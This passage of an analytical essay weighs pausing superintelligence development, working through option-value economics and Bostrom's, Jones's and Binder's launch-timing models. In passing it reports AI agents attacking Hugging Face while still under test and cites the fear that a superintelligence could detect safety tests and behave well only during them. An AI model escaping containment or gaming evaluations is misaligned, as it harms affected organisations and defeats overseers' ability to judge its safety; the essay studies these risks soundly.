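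Other restrictions have ended. The US government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a later essay by Kapoor and Narayanan, recounts how court rulings and executive action eventually undid those restrictions. OpenAI's August pause lasted only about two weeks. These cases suggest that governments can reverse a national rule and that companies soon end their own pauses. They are little guide to a worldwide ban, because no country would be free to continue and show the others the benefits they were giving up.

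Bostrom also worries that computing power would build up during the pause. If engineers kept making better chips and algorithms while nobody trained larger models, developers could make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended, and people would have had less practice living with AI of intermediate strength.

Lifland's example of the postponed training run is indirect evidence that progress can catch up after a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that neural networks had to wait for better hardware, and they improved quickly once it was available. It is much less certain that a sudden leap would be more dangerous than steady progress, because researchers would have had the whole pause to work on safety. The worry about a leap is also hard to reconcile with the highest estimates of deaths from delay, which assume that medicine never catches up. A pause that covered chip production would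 reduce the build-up of chips, but it would also slow medicine for longer.

The evidence is better for Bostrom's claim that work would move elsewhere. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leading ones, and point out that AI has no scarce physical ingredient comparable to enriched uranium. A company or country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead.

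Developers differ in how careful they are, though the ones who took over would not necessarily be less careful. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo's safety culture with the much laxer one at Uber's self-driving unit. Waymo won, partly because regulators could punish its less careful competitors. A pause that bound only the careful companies would reverse that advantage.

To avoid this, Bostrom would prefer that the leading developer use part of its lead to take extra precautions. That pause ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But it can't last longer than the lead, which he puts at a few months. An international agreement could last much longer and leave fewer places for the work to go, but somebody would have to enforce it. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of inspections and diplomacy, and sometimes military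 confrontation. So the pauses that would best stop work from moving elsewhere are also the most likely to become bans.

Finally, other dangers persist during a pause, including those from present AI systems, which could already attack real organisations in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. More advanced AI might help protect them, but so would money and better use of existing tools, and a pause would prevent neither. A pandemic or a war that advanced AI would have prevented is a stronger example, though it counts mostly against a ban lasting decades rather than a pause of a few months.

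Bostrom also warns that if people pause too early, they may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. OpenAI paused in August 2026 and was still willing to pause again in September. But both pauses followed incidents, and people might be less patient with a pause not connected to a visible problem.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision under uncertainty. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied choices about developing natural areas, and Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. The government knows what the crops would be worth but not the forest. Clearing the forest can't be undone, but if the government waits, it may learn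 whether the forest contains valuable genetic material, and it can still clear the land if there is none. Keeping that choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected benefits leaves out.

The same reasoning applies to launching an AI system. Suppose success is worth 100, failure is worth −500, and never launching is worth 0, measured in lives, life-years or any other unit that fits both success and failure. Suppose also that the chance of failure is 10% and that waiting loses 10 units.

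| Choice | If the system is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 100 | −500 | 40 |
| Wait, find out which it is, and launch only if safe | 90 | −10 | 80 |
| Wait, find out nothing, and launch anyway | 90 | −510 | 30 |

The failure is equally irreversible in every row. Waiting is better than launching now if it reveals whether the system is safe, and worse if it reveals nothing.

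Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how they are related. Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is how much learning adds to the value of waiting, which here is 80 − 30 = 50. The net value of waiting is how much better it is than acting now, which is 80 − 40 = 40. The quasi-option value can't be negative in this example, since people can always ignore what they learn. But if waiting reveals nothing, the quasi-option value is zero and the net value is 30 − 40 = −10.

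Fisher and Hanemann (1985) wrote *Quasi-Option Value* partly to correct an economist who had confused the two. They also repeat the original 1974 article's point that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility lowers the action's expected benefits, and people should then weigh the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

If the failure in the example were reversible, as with a drug that its maker could withdraw, the loss might be 50 instead of 500. Launching now would then be worth 85, while waiting would be worth 80 even if it revealed for certain whether the product would fail. It would be better to launch and correct any failure.

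Real tests are never as good as the one in the table. A test that passed every safe system would have to catch more than 20% of the dangerous ones to make waiting worthwhile. False alarms raise that threshold. If a test caught half of the dangerous systems but permanently rejected a fifth of the safe ones, waiting would be worth 37, slightly less than launching immediately.

Waiting can also be worthwhile if researchers use the time to make the system safer, even if they never find out whether it was dangerous. In the example, they would have to reduce the chance of failure from 10% to below about 8.3%.

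The same calculation can include the risk that a pause becomes a permanent ban. If waiting would show for certain whether a system is dangerous, it is better than launching now as long as the chance of a ban is below 44%. If waiting instead provided a test that caught half of the dangerous systems and gave no false alarms, the limit would be 23%. So a moderate risk of a permanent ban can be enough to reject a pause only if we would learn little from it.

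People who think failure is nearly certain don't need to appeal to option value. In the example, launching an untested system is worse than never launching once the chance of failure is above about 17%. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the risk is far higher, so their case for a ban doesn't depend on learning anything in the next year or two.

For everyone else, a lot depends on whether people can learn through research before the irreversible step or only by taking it, a distinction Fisher and Hanemann draw. Biologists can study the plants in a forest without clearing it, but an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. If the information comes only from development, the case for some development is stronger, and how much depends on how large a trial the company needs.

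AI is a mixture of the two. Researchers can study existing models during a pause, and a company can build a stronger model and test it before releasing it, although the July attack showed that containment can fail during such testing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the most important fact about a superintelligence, how it behaves when it can win, can be learned only after the irreversible step. If they are right, a delay for testing is worth less than the table suggests, and its value depends more on researchers developing a theory good enough to predict that behaviour.

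Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that it might really be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until better measurements settled the question. Waiting has option value when research can settle a question, so their description of the risk is a reason to wait, provided that the answer comes in a reasonable time and rivals don't launch first. They still oppose restrictions on building AI for other reasons, including that such rules are hard to enforce and concentrate power in a few companies.

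Irreversibility therefore favours delay only to the extent that people learn something or make the system safer in the meantime. A year in which researchers test a new model and fix the problems they find could do far more good than harm, even though the deaths during that year can't be reversed. If they spend the year waiting for a law to expire and then launch the same system with the same risk, those deaths will have brought no benefit.

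## What do models of the best launch date conclude?

If waiting is worthwhile only while it makes AI safer or teaches people something, it stops being worthwhile at some point. Several writers have built mathematical models to find that point. Bostrom's model, the most detailed, calculates the launch date that would give people now alive the most remaining years of life.

### Launching now or never

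Bostrom starts by comparing launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it and another 1,400 with it. The first figure is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). The second is based on the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. If medicine kept everyone at that rate for ever, the average person would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years, or about 1,400.

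Suppose that launching kills everyone at once with probability *x*. It raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. More generally, let *m*₀ be the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence and *m*₁ the chance after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

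*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The table gives the highest acceptable risk, including for a case where AI adds only 20 years to people's lives.

| Quality of life after success | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young adults. But nobody has shown that medicine can stop ageing, and the figure assumes that the death rate stays at 0.07% for centuries, despite any wars or disasters. The 60-year column assumes much less medical progress and still allows a one-in-three risk.

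The 97% figure applies only if the alternative is never to launch. If the risk is 97% today and 87% next year, almost anyone should wait. Waiting would raise the chance of surviving the launch from 3% to 13%, and on Bostrom's assumptions a person would have only a 2.5% chance of dying in the meantime.

### Waiting for a safer launch

In Bostrom's second model, the risk falls by a fixed proportion each year as researchers make AI safer. With 10% progress a year, a risk of 50% becomes 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. The table shows some of the waiting times that give people the longest life expectancy.

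| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

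Most of the waits are shorter than ten years. If safety research is very fast, it finishes the job quickly. If it is very slow, people die waiting for an improvement that hardly comes. The longest waits come in between, when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but still worth having. (One entry in Bostrom's full table seems to be a slip. He gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but his formula gives 31.4.)

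### The launch rule

A simple rule produces all these waiting times. Suppose the risk is now *p*, and that it falls at a rate *r*. A successful launch gives each person 1/*m*₁ more years on average. Putting the launch off slightly has a benefit, because the risk falls by *r* × *p* for each year of delay and people are alive during the delay itself. It also has a cost, because a person has a chance *m*₀ per year of dying first and so missing a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − *p*. The benefit and the cost are equal when

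*r* × *p* ÷ *m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m*₁

Multiplying both sides by *m*₁ and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

People should wait until the risk falls to this level, then launch. If the risk is already lower, they should launch immediately.

With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and a risk that falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the rule is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. (A fall of 10% a year corresponds to *r* = 0.105, because the risk falls continuously.) A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, which matches the table and the formula in Bostrom's appendix.

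By a rough calculation, waiting another year is much better at a risk of 50%, but worse at a risk of 10%. At 50%, another year of safety work lowers the risk by 5 percentage points, which adds 70 years of expected life (5% of 1,400 years). The 2.5% chance of dying during that year subtracts about 18 years. At 10%, the safety work adds only 14 years, and the chance of dying subtracts about 32.

The rule also limits how high the acceptable risk can go. If success made people immortal, *m*₁ would be zero, and the acceptable risk would rise only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Bostrom similarly argues that no improvement in quality of life can raise the acceptable risk above a fixed limit. The prospect of a longer or better life gives people more reason to launch, but also more reason to avoid a failed launch that would deprive them of it. The 1,400 years therefore account for the 97% figure but have little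 effect on the best date. With 140 years instead, the acceptable risk would still be 14%.

### Which death rate to use

The 1/40 figure matters much more because it is over three times the present death rate of 0.76% a year. It gives the right average for people's remaining years of life but overstates how many die early. Bostrom gives no results for the actual rate, but they can be calculated from his formula. The waits below assume a starting risk of 50%.

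| Yearly fall in risk | Launch at, with 2.5% dying each year | Wait | Launch at, with 0.76% dying each year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 39% | 25 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years | 6% | 20 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years | 1.0% | 5.7 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years | 0.3% | 2.2 years |

With the present death rate, the acceptable risk in the 10% case falls by two-thirds and the wait doubles. In the 1% case, the advice changes from launching at once to waiting 25 years.

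The present death rate is too low to use for waits this long, however, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. The rule still works if the death rate changes, as long as *m*₀ is the rate at launch among people alive today. If that rate had risen to 1.25%, the acceptable risk would be 10%, and safety research would take about 15 years to reduce the risk from 50% to that level.

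So in the 10% case, the best answer under Bostrom's other assumptions is between 6% and 19%. It is probably nearer 6%, because in 15 years about half of the people alive today will be in their mid-forties or younger.

People of different ages should also want different dates. If the launch risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should accept a risk of up to 48%, while someone with a 0.1% chance should wait until the risk is below 0.3%, or until they are older. Bostrom reaches the same conclusion about age without these figures, and adds that the poor and the unhappy have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. He argues that a government that gives extra weight to the worst off should launch sooner.

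Bostrom rejects the view that a person who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. If that were right, the old would have little to gain from a launch and the young would have a lot to lose, so the best date would be much later. He argues that people may see little value in great age now because it usually brings illness and loneliness, and superintelligence is supposed to cure at least the illness. He also cites a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

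### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then changes the way the model values future years. Each row of the table below adds an assumption to the row before it.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic timing model | 8 months | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
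| Future years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after success | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years lose value as they add up | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting makes a very long life much less valuable. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and 40 years are worth about 18. Success is then worth less than twice the life people already have, instead of 35 times. If the only alternative is never to launch, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to about 44%. This is why never launching is the best choice in Bostrom's discounted results when a system's risk is 50% and will not fall.

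If life after a successful launch is much better, impatience can favour launching earlier instead, because waiting postpones the better life. If life becomes twice as good and an initial 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 7.7 years at a discount rate of 1.5% and 5.7 years at 5%.

The last row adds an aversion to gambling with one's life, which Bostrom takes from health economics, and it lengthens most of the waits a little. Bostrom concludes that this caution doesn't change the overall picture. That is fair when safety research is fast, as in the last column, where the wait hardly changes. When progress is only 1% a year, the best launch date moves from now to 29 years away and back to now, depending on how much people value the distant future and how good they expect it to be.

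### Moving fast, then pausing

So far, safety progress in the model has been steady. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers can then study that system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and can use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow after they have solved the easier problems.

He represents this with invented rates. The risk falls at 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after the system exists, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. At these rates, safety work reduces the risk by 30% within the first 3.6 months and by nearly half within the first 1.3 years.

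The best policy is then usually a short pause between building the system and launching it. If the system exists today and the slower of the two rates applies after the first 1.3 years, the best pause is 1.3 years for a risk of 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for a risk of 80%.

If the system is still years away, building it sooner can even be best. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years, and safety research would reduce the risk by 5% a year until then. Those five years would lower the risk by 23%, whereas 1.3 years of research with the actual system would lower it by 48%. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, in Bostrom's model it is therefore best to build the system immediately, if possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. If the risk is 80%, it is best to use the whole five years and then pause for another 2.2.

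The advice to pause late rather than early is plausible, since researchers can probably learn more from the real system. The length of the pause is much less certain. Many of the model's pauses last exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the times when Bostrom assumed progress would slow. If he had assumed two years of fast progress, the model would often have produced a two-year pause. He gives reasons for expecting progress to slow, but no evidence about when it will.

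A short pause can also leave a high risk. If a system with a 50% risk exists today, the best launch date in the model is 1.3 years away, when launching would still carry about a 26% chance of killing everyone. This is again partly because of the assumed death rate. When Bostrom lets the death rate fall to 1 in 1,400 before the launch, the best pause in that case lengthens to 6.3 years, and with a discount rate of 1.5% it is 14.9 years. He notes that if people became confident that a treatment would soon slow ageing by 90%, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

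The model also assumes that all the danger comes at launch, so researchers can study a finished superintelligence for a year without any risk of it escaping. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them, so building the system faster could bring the danger forward too. Somebody would have to be able to pause for 1.3 years, and Bostrom puts the leading developer's advantage at a few months. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

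### Adding safety tests

Unlike the models so far, Bostrom's last version assumes that the people in charge don't know how dangerous the system is. When the system first exists, its risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Researchers test it each time their work has lowered the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so one with a 20% risk passes four times out of five.

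A single test result can still be informative. The average risk is 50% before any test. Ignoring the safety work between tests, one pass would lower it to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%.

When the developer can test the system, the best launch date depends on the results. The developer launches soon if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Testing is an improvement in both scenarios, because in the second, launching about two years sooner can be worth the slightly higher risk.

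The improvement is small, at most 3.6% in the value that the model maximises. Bostrom attributes this to the tests being rare and insensitive. But in one way his tests are better than real ones might be, because in his model a more dangerous system is always more likely to fail. If a superintelligence could recognise a test and behave well during it, as Yudkowsky and Soares fear, passing would be much weaker evidence that the risk was low.

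### Trading risk for economic growth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for higher consumption. A journal published the final version in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

In his simpler model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so the AI is worth using. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less need for further growth. They should turn the AI off once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

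When people should stop using the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, *γ*. If *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, however rich they already are. If *γ* is 2 or more, welfare approaches a maximum as consumption grows. Jones finds that with *γ* = 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With *γ* = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. With *γ* = 3, they should accept a total risk of 2%.

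If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, it is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption from the start, and people should never use the AI, whatever the value of *γ*. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

His second model has a single gamble at the start and allows AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking. In the last two columns, AI makes consumption infinite straight away.

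| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. Halving the death rate is worth a much larger risk, because extra years of life do not lose value as extra money does. In Jones's model, each future year counts 1% less than the one before. With a 1% death rate, a person's remaining life is then worth 50 years, and halving the death rate raises that to 67. Someone could accept a 25% chance of losing the 67 years and still expect to have 50. That 25% is close to the figures in the bottom row.

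The same reasoning helps explain why Bostrom's 97% is so much higher. If AI reduced the death rate in Jones's model to 1 in 1,400, the remaining life would be worth about 93 years. The acceptable risk would be about 46% before counting any extra consumption. Most of the difference between 46% and 97% comes from discounting.

Jones also tries a lower discount rate, and its effect depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and *γ* = 2, the lower rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI leaves the death rate unchanged, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The second result depends partly on his assumption that the birth rate never changes, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births each year, he finds that doubling everyone's lifespan is worth a risk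 of up to 50%.

The model behind the table, like Bostrom's first model, compares using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that waiting while researchers reduce the risk may be better. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, added the option of waiting to the simpler model, along with ordinary economic growth of 2% a year when the AI is off. In one case, the ordinary growth alone cut the best period of AI use from 37 years to 15.

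Houlden then tested a six-month pause that lowered the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI that made the economy grow by 30% a year. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good. It helped only when extra consumption lost its value slowly and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger risk reduction. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the future by about 3%. Houlden also calculated the ideal length of a pause, but the code contained an error. In August 2025 Houlden reported that, with the error corrected, a pause is best in some cases. These results weigh only economic gains against risk, so they leave out longer lives, which have the largest effect in Jones's own model.

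*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from what the United States in effect spent on fighting Covid. The figures in Jones's earlier paper suggest why the right amount to spend on AI risk could be large. They put the value of a life at about $10 million, so removing a 0.1% chance of death would be worth about $10,000 to each American, a quarter of average annual consumption per person. If money can make AI safer as effectively as time can, spending more would avoid some of the deaths from delay.

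### Humanity's survival and the race to launch

Binder's 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which estimated that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble, uses a model much like Bostrom's. Binder maximises humanity's chance of survival instead of the life expectancy of people now alive. In the model, superintelligence might kill everyone, but once it is running safely it protects people from other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics.

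The launch rule is almost the same, except that ordinary deaths no longer count and *m*₀ becomes the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1% and the risk from AI falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under this rule is when the AI risk reaches about 1%. Bostrom's figure for the same rate of safety progress is higher, at 19%, because an individual is far more likely to die in a given year than humanity is.

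Governments may be somewhere in between. One that saw a 1% chance each year of its own destruction in a war would launch once the risk of extinction from AI fell to about 9%. Binder points out that publishing a new safety technique could therefore raise the chance of extinction. If the technique lowered the risk from 15% to 8%, this government would launch, while humanity would still be better off waiting.

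Both models assume that a single person or government decides when to launch. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models a race in which each side can launch before the other. Economic theory usually predicts that investors will delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan attributes this to competition to be first. If Tan is right, the best date in a model like Bostrom's may be one that no competitor would choose, even if they all agreed with his figures.

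### What the answers depend on

The most important unknown in the timing models is how quickly waiting reduces the risk. With Bostrom's death rate, the acceptable risk is 32% if safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year, 19% if by 10%, and 10% if by 20%. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research lowers the risk, and it is not clear how anyone could, since nobody can observe the probability itself. The starting risk has no effect on the acceptable level, but it determines how long the wait will be. Estimates of the starting risk range from a few percent to near certainty.

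There is better evidence for the other inputs. Governments count deaths, so forecasters can predict the death rate of people now alive fairly well for the next 20 years. Health economists have studied how people weigh a longer life against a risk of dying sooner, and Bostrom takes his weighting from their results. Jones's value of a year of life also comes from a large body of research. But these studies deal with ordinary gains, such as a few more years of life or a slightly higher income. Applying their results to a life of 1,400 years or a 55-fold rise in consumption is a large extrapolation.

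Using the launch rule would also require a fairly accurate estimate of the current risk. With 10% progress a year, the acceptable risk is between 6% and 19%, depending on the death rate. Bostrom says the tests in his model usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

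## Do future generations count, and must people consent to the risk?

Thalidomide and the hormone DES injured children in the womb, and nobody doubted that those injuries counted. But no drug has threatened to stop future generations from existing, so economists who counted the deaths from slow approval never had to decide whether people who might never exist matter. An AI catastrophe would kill everyone alive and prevent any later generations from existing. People who count those lost future lives will usually favour a much longer delay.

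### Existing people and possible people

On a person-affecting view, the only effects that count are those on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. A couple who decide not to have a child do not wrong that child, because the child never exists. Similarly, humanity would not wrong later generations by failing to create them, and an AI catastrophe is only as bad as its effect on the people it kills. On an impersonal view, the lives of possible future people count too, even if our choice decides whether they exist, so preventing those lives is a loss if they would be good.

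In the 1980s the philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out a difficulty with the person-affecting view. Large policies change who is born, because they change when couples meet and conceive. If a government buries nuclear waste carelessly and the waste injures people two centuries later, most of those people would never have existed under a more careful policy. As long as their lives are worth living, a strict person-affecting view implies that the carelessness made none of them worse off, which is hard to accept. The impersonal view avoids this problem but has another, because it lets enough possible people outweigh anything that happens to the living.

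Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in his models of the best launch date. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but set that work aside because the paper was already long, and he thinks he may never do it. Häggström complains in *Full speed ahead!* that this lets Bostrom publish a case for speed and then disown it as merely what one moral view implies. The complaint is a little unfair, since philosophers often work out the implications of a view without endorsing it. But the omission matters, because Bostrom took the impersonal view in his best-known earlier paper on delay and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

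### Astronomical waste

That paper, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts from the idea that an advanced civilisation could settle other stars and support far more people than Earth can. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling nearby galaxies loses about 100 trillion potential human lives. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed.

The reason is that the galaxies will last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for *L* years, a delay of *T* years loses a fraction *T*/*L* of that future. Lowering the chance of extinction by an amount *Δ* saves a fraction *Δ* of it. The delay is therefore worthwhile if

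*T* < *Δ* × *L*

If *L* is a billion years, a one-percentage-point fall in risk is worth a delay of up to 10 million years, which is roughly Bostrom's figure. If only people now alive count and AI would prevent all deaths, the same fall is worth a delay of about 16 months.

Counting future people also lowers the risk reduction needed for a delay to break even. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people could still live on this planet. With that many lives at stake, a year's delay that led to 62 million deaths would break even if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 160 million, instead of 1 in 130.

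Häggström is wary of such calculations. He calculates that an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone causes 8,000 expected deaths among the living, and 10 billion if future people count. He compares this reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven justifies any earthly sacrifice, and notes that decision theorists have never agreed on when such reasoning is valid. He also thinks it is unnecessary, because AI could kill the people now alive within a few years.

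Another objection is that humanity may not have such a long future, even if AI goes well. A *Summary* of *High Risk, Low Reward*, a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, explains that a high risk of extinction makes future centuries less valuable, because humanity will probably not survive to see them. If the risk is 10% in every century, humanity can expect to survive nine more centuries, and removing all of this century's risk would add only one. With *L* at about 1,000 years, a one-percentage-point fall in AI risk would be worth a delay of ten years instead of 10 million.

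Reducing the risk from AI is overwhelmingly valuable only if people can later eliminate most of the other dangers. Bostrom hopes that superintelligence would help them do that. Someone who shares his hope has reason to make very sure that the launch succeeds, but also reason not to delay it for ever.

### The launch rule when humanity's survival is the goal

If the goal is humanity's survival, as in Binder's model, the cost of waiting is the yearly chance *h* that something other than AI destroys humanity first. With the AI risk falling at a rate *r*, people should launch when it has fallen to

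*p* = *h* ÷ (*h* + *r*)

The table compares the results for an AI risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| What the rule protects | Yearly chance of losing it while waiting | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives of people now alive | 2.5% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| Humanity's survival | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| Humanity's survival | 0.01% | 0.09% | 59 years |

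The 0.1% is only an illustration. It adds up to about 10% a century, and nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

In that row, waiting 38 years instead of 9.4 raises humanity's chance of survival from about 81% to 95%. In a population of today's size, that gain saves about 1.2 billion lives in expectation. But at the present death rate, nearly 1.8 billion more people would die during the extra years. If AI would have saved all of them, the longer wait loses more lives than it saves, and it is worthwhile only because later generations are counted.

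The calculation also assumes that safety research keeps lowering the risk by 10% a year for nearly four decades. If the risk fell by only 2% a year, people would accept a higher risk of just under 5%, but they would have to wait about 117 years to reach it. Almost everyone now alive would be dead by then, so on this view the living could be asked to give up the whole benefit for people who do not yet exist.

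### Do possible people outweigh the living?

If 10¹⁶ possible people count fully, the 8.2 billion people now alive make up less than a millionth of the total. In an online discussion of Bostrom's 2026 paper, a supporter of faster AI objected that no moral theory deserves to be taken seriously if it treats billions of real people as negligible.

One answer is that future people can matter without counting as much as the living. In an exchange with Matthew Barnett, who defends faster development, a critic said that people can object to hurrying without being strong longtermists (who think the far future matters most), as long as they give significant value to people not yet born. If each possible person counts for a millionth as much as a living one, the 10¹⁶ possible people together count for as much as 10 billion living people, and the break-even for a year's delay in the 100% case falls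 from 0.76 points to 0.34. The living still make up nearly half of the total. The weight of a millionth is arbitrary, however, and with a weight of a trillionth the future would hardly matter.

A modest concern for the future can also affect policy without astronomical numbers. In the model in Jones's *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, the best amount to spend on making AI safer averages more than 8% of national income across many simulations. Adding a little altruism towards future generations raises that amount substantially.

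Barnett replied to the critic that AI systems that had escaped human control might still be conscious. If so, a future without humans could still contain a great many lives that matter. That possibility weakens the impersonal argument for delay. But nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or have lives worth living, and the humans they killed would gain nothing either way.

Another answer appeals to what living people want. Many hope that their grandchildren will have children and that humanity will continue long after they die. If their interests include these hopes, extinction is worse for them than losing only their remaining years, even on a person-affecting view. Häggström says he cares about future generations himself and that Bostrom's analysis leaves this out.

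It is hard to measure how much people care whether humanity continues. A critic in the online discussion imagines that everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives out a happy life, and expects almost any politician to call that a disaster. Defenders of Bostrom's approach point out that people are having fewer children and that their governments spend far more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate. Falling birth rates are weak evidence, though, because a couple can want humanity to continue without wanting another child.

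In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills most of humanity with one that kills everyone. Most people did not think extinction was uniquely bad when asked in plain terms, but many more did when told that survivors would go on to build a very good future. People seem to care about the future, but their concern depends on how the question leads them to picture it.

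Another objection to counting only the living is that every generation could reason the same way. If ten successive generations had each accepted a 19% chance of extinction for the sake of longer lives, humanity would have had only about a 12% chance of surviving. Bostrom could answer that a successful launch would end the need for further gambles, but the people who took the risk would still have left the danger to later generations out of their calculation.

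### Is a death during a delay a harm or a missed benefit?

Bostrom describes deaths during a delay as a cost. The supporter of faster AI in the online discussion went further and called them a grave harm that a pause would do to billions of people. Another participant replied that people who might have found a cure, but didn't, have not harmed those who suffer without one. A cancer patient can sue a factory that released the carcinogen, but not a scientist who retired a year before he would have discovered the cure, or an agency that refused to fund the research.

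The supporter answered with the case of a gunman who stops a surgeon about to save a patient. The gunman clearly harms the patient. In the supporter's view, a government that stops AI companies by force also does harm, whereas an agency that declines to fund research merely fails to help.

The other participant doubted that force makes the difference. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything. Forcing a scientist to retire harms the scientist, but the people a future discovery would have saved had no right to the scientist's work.

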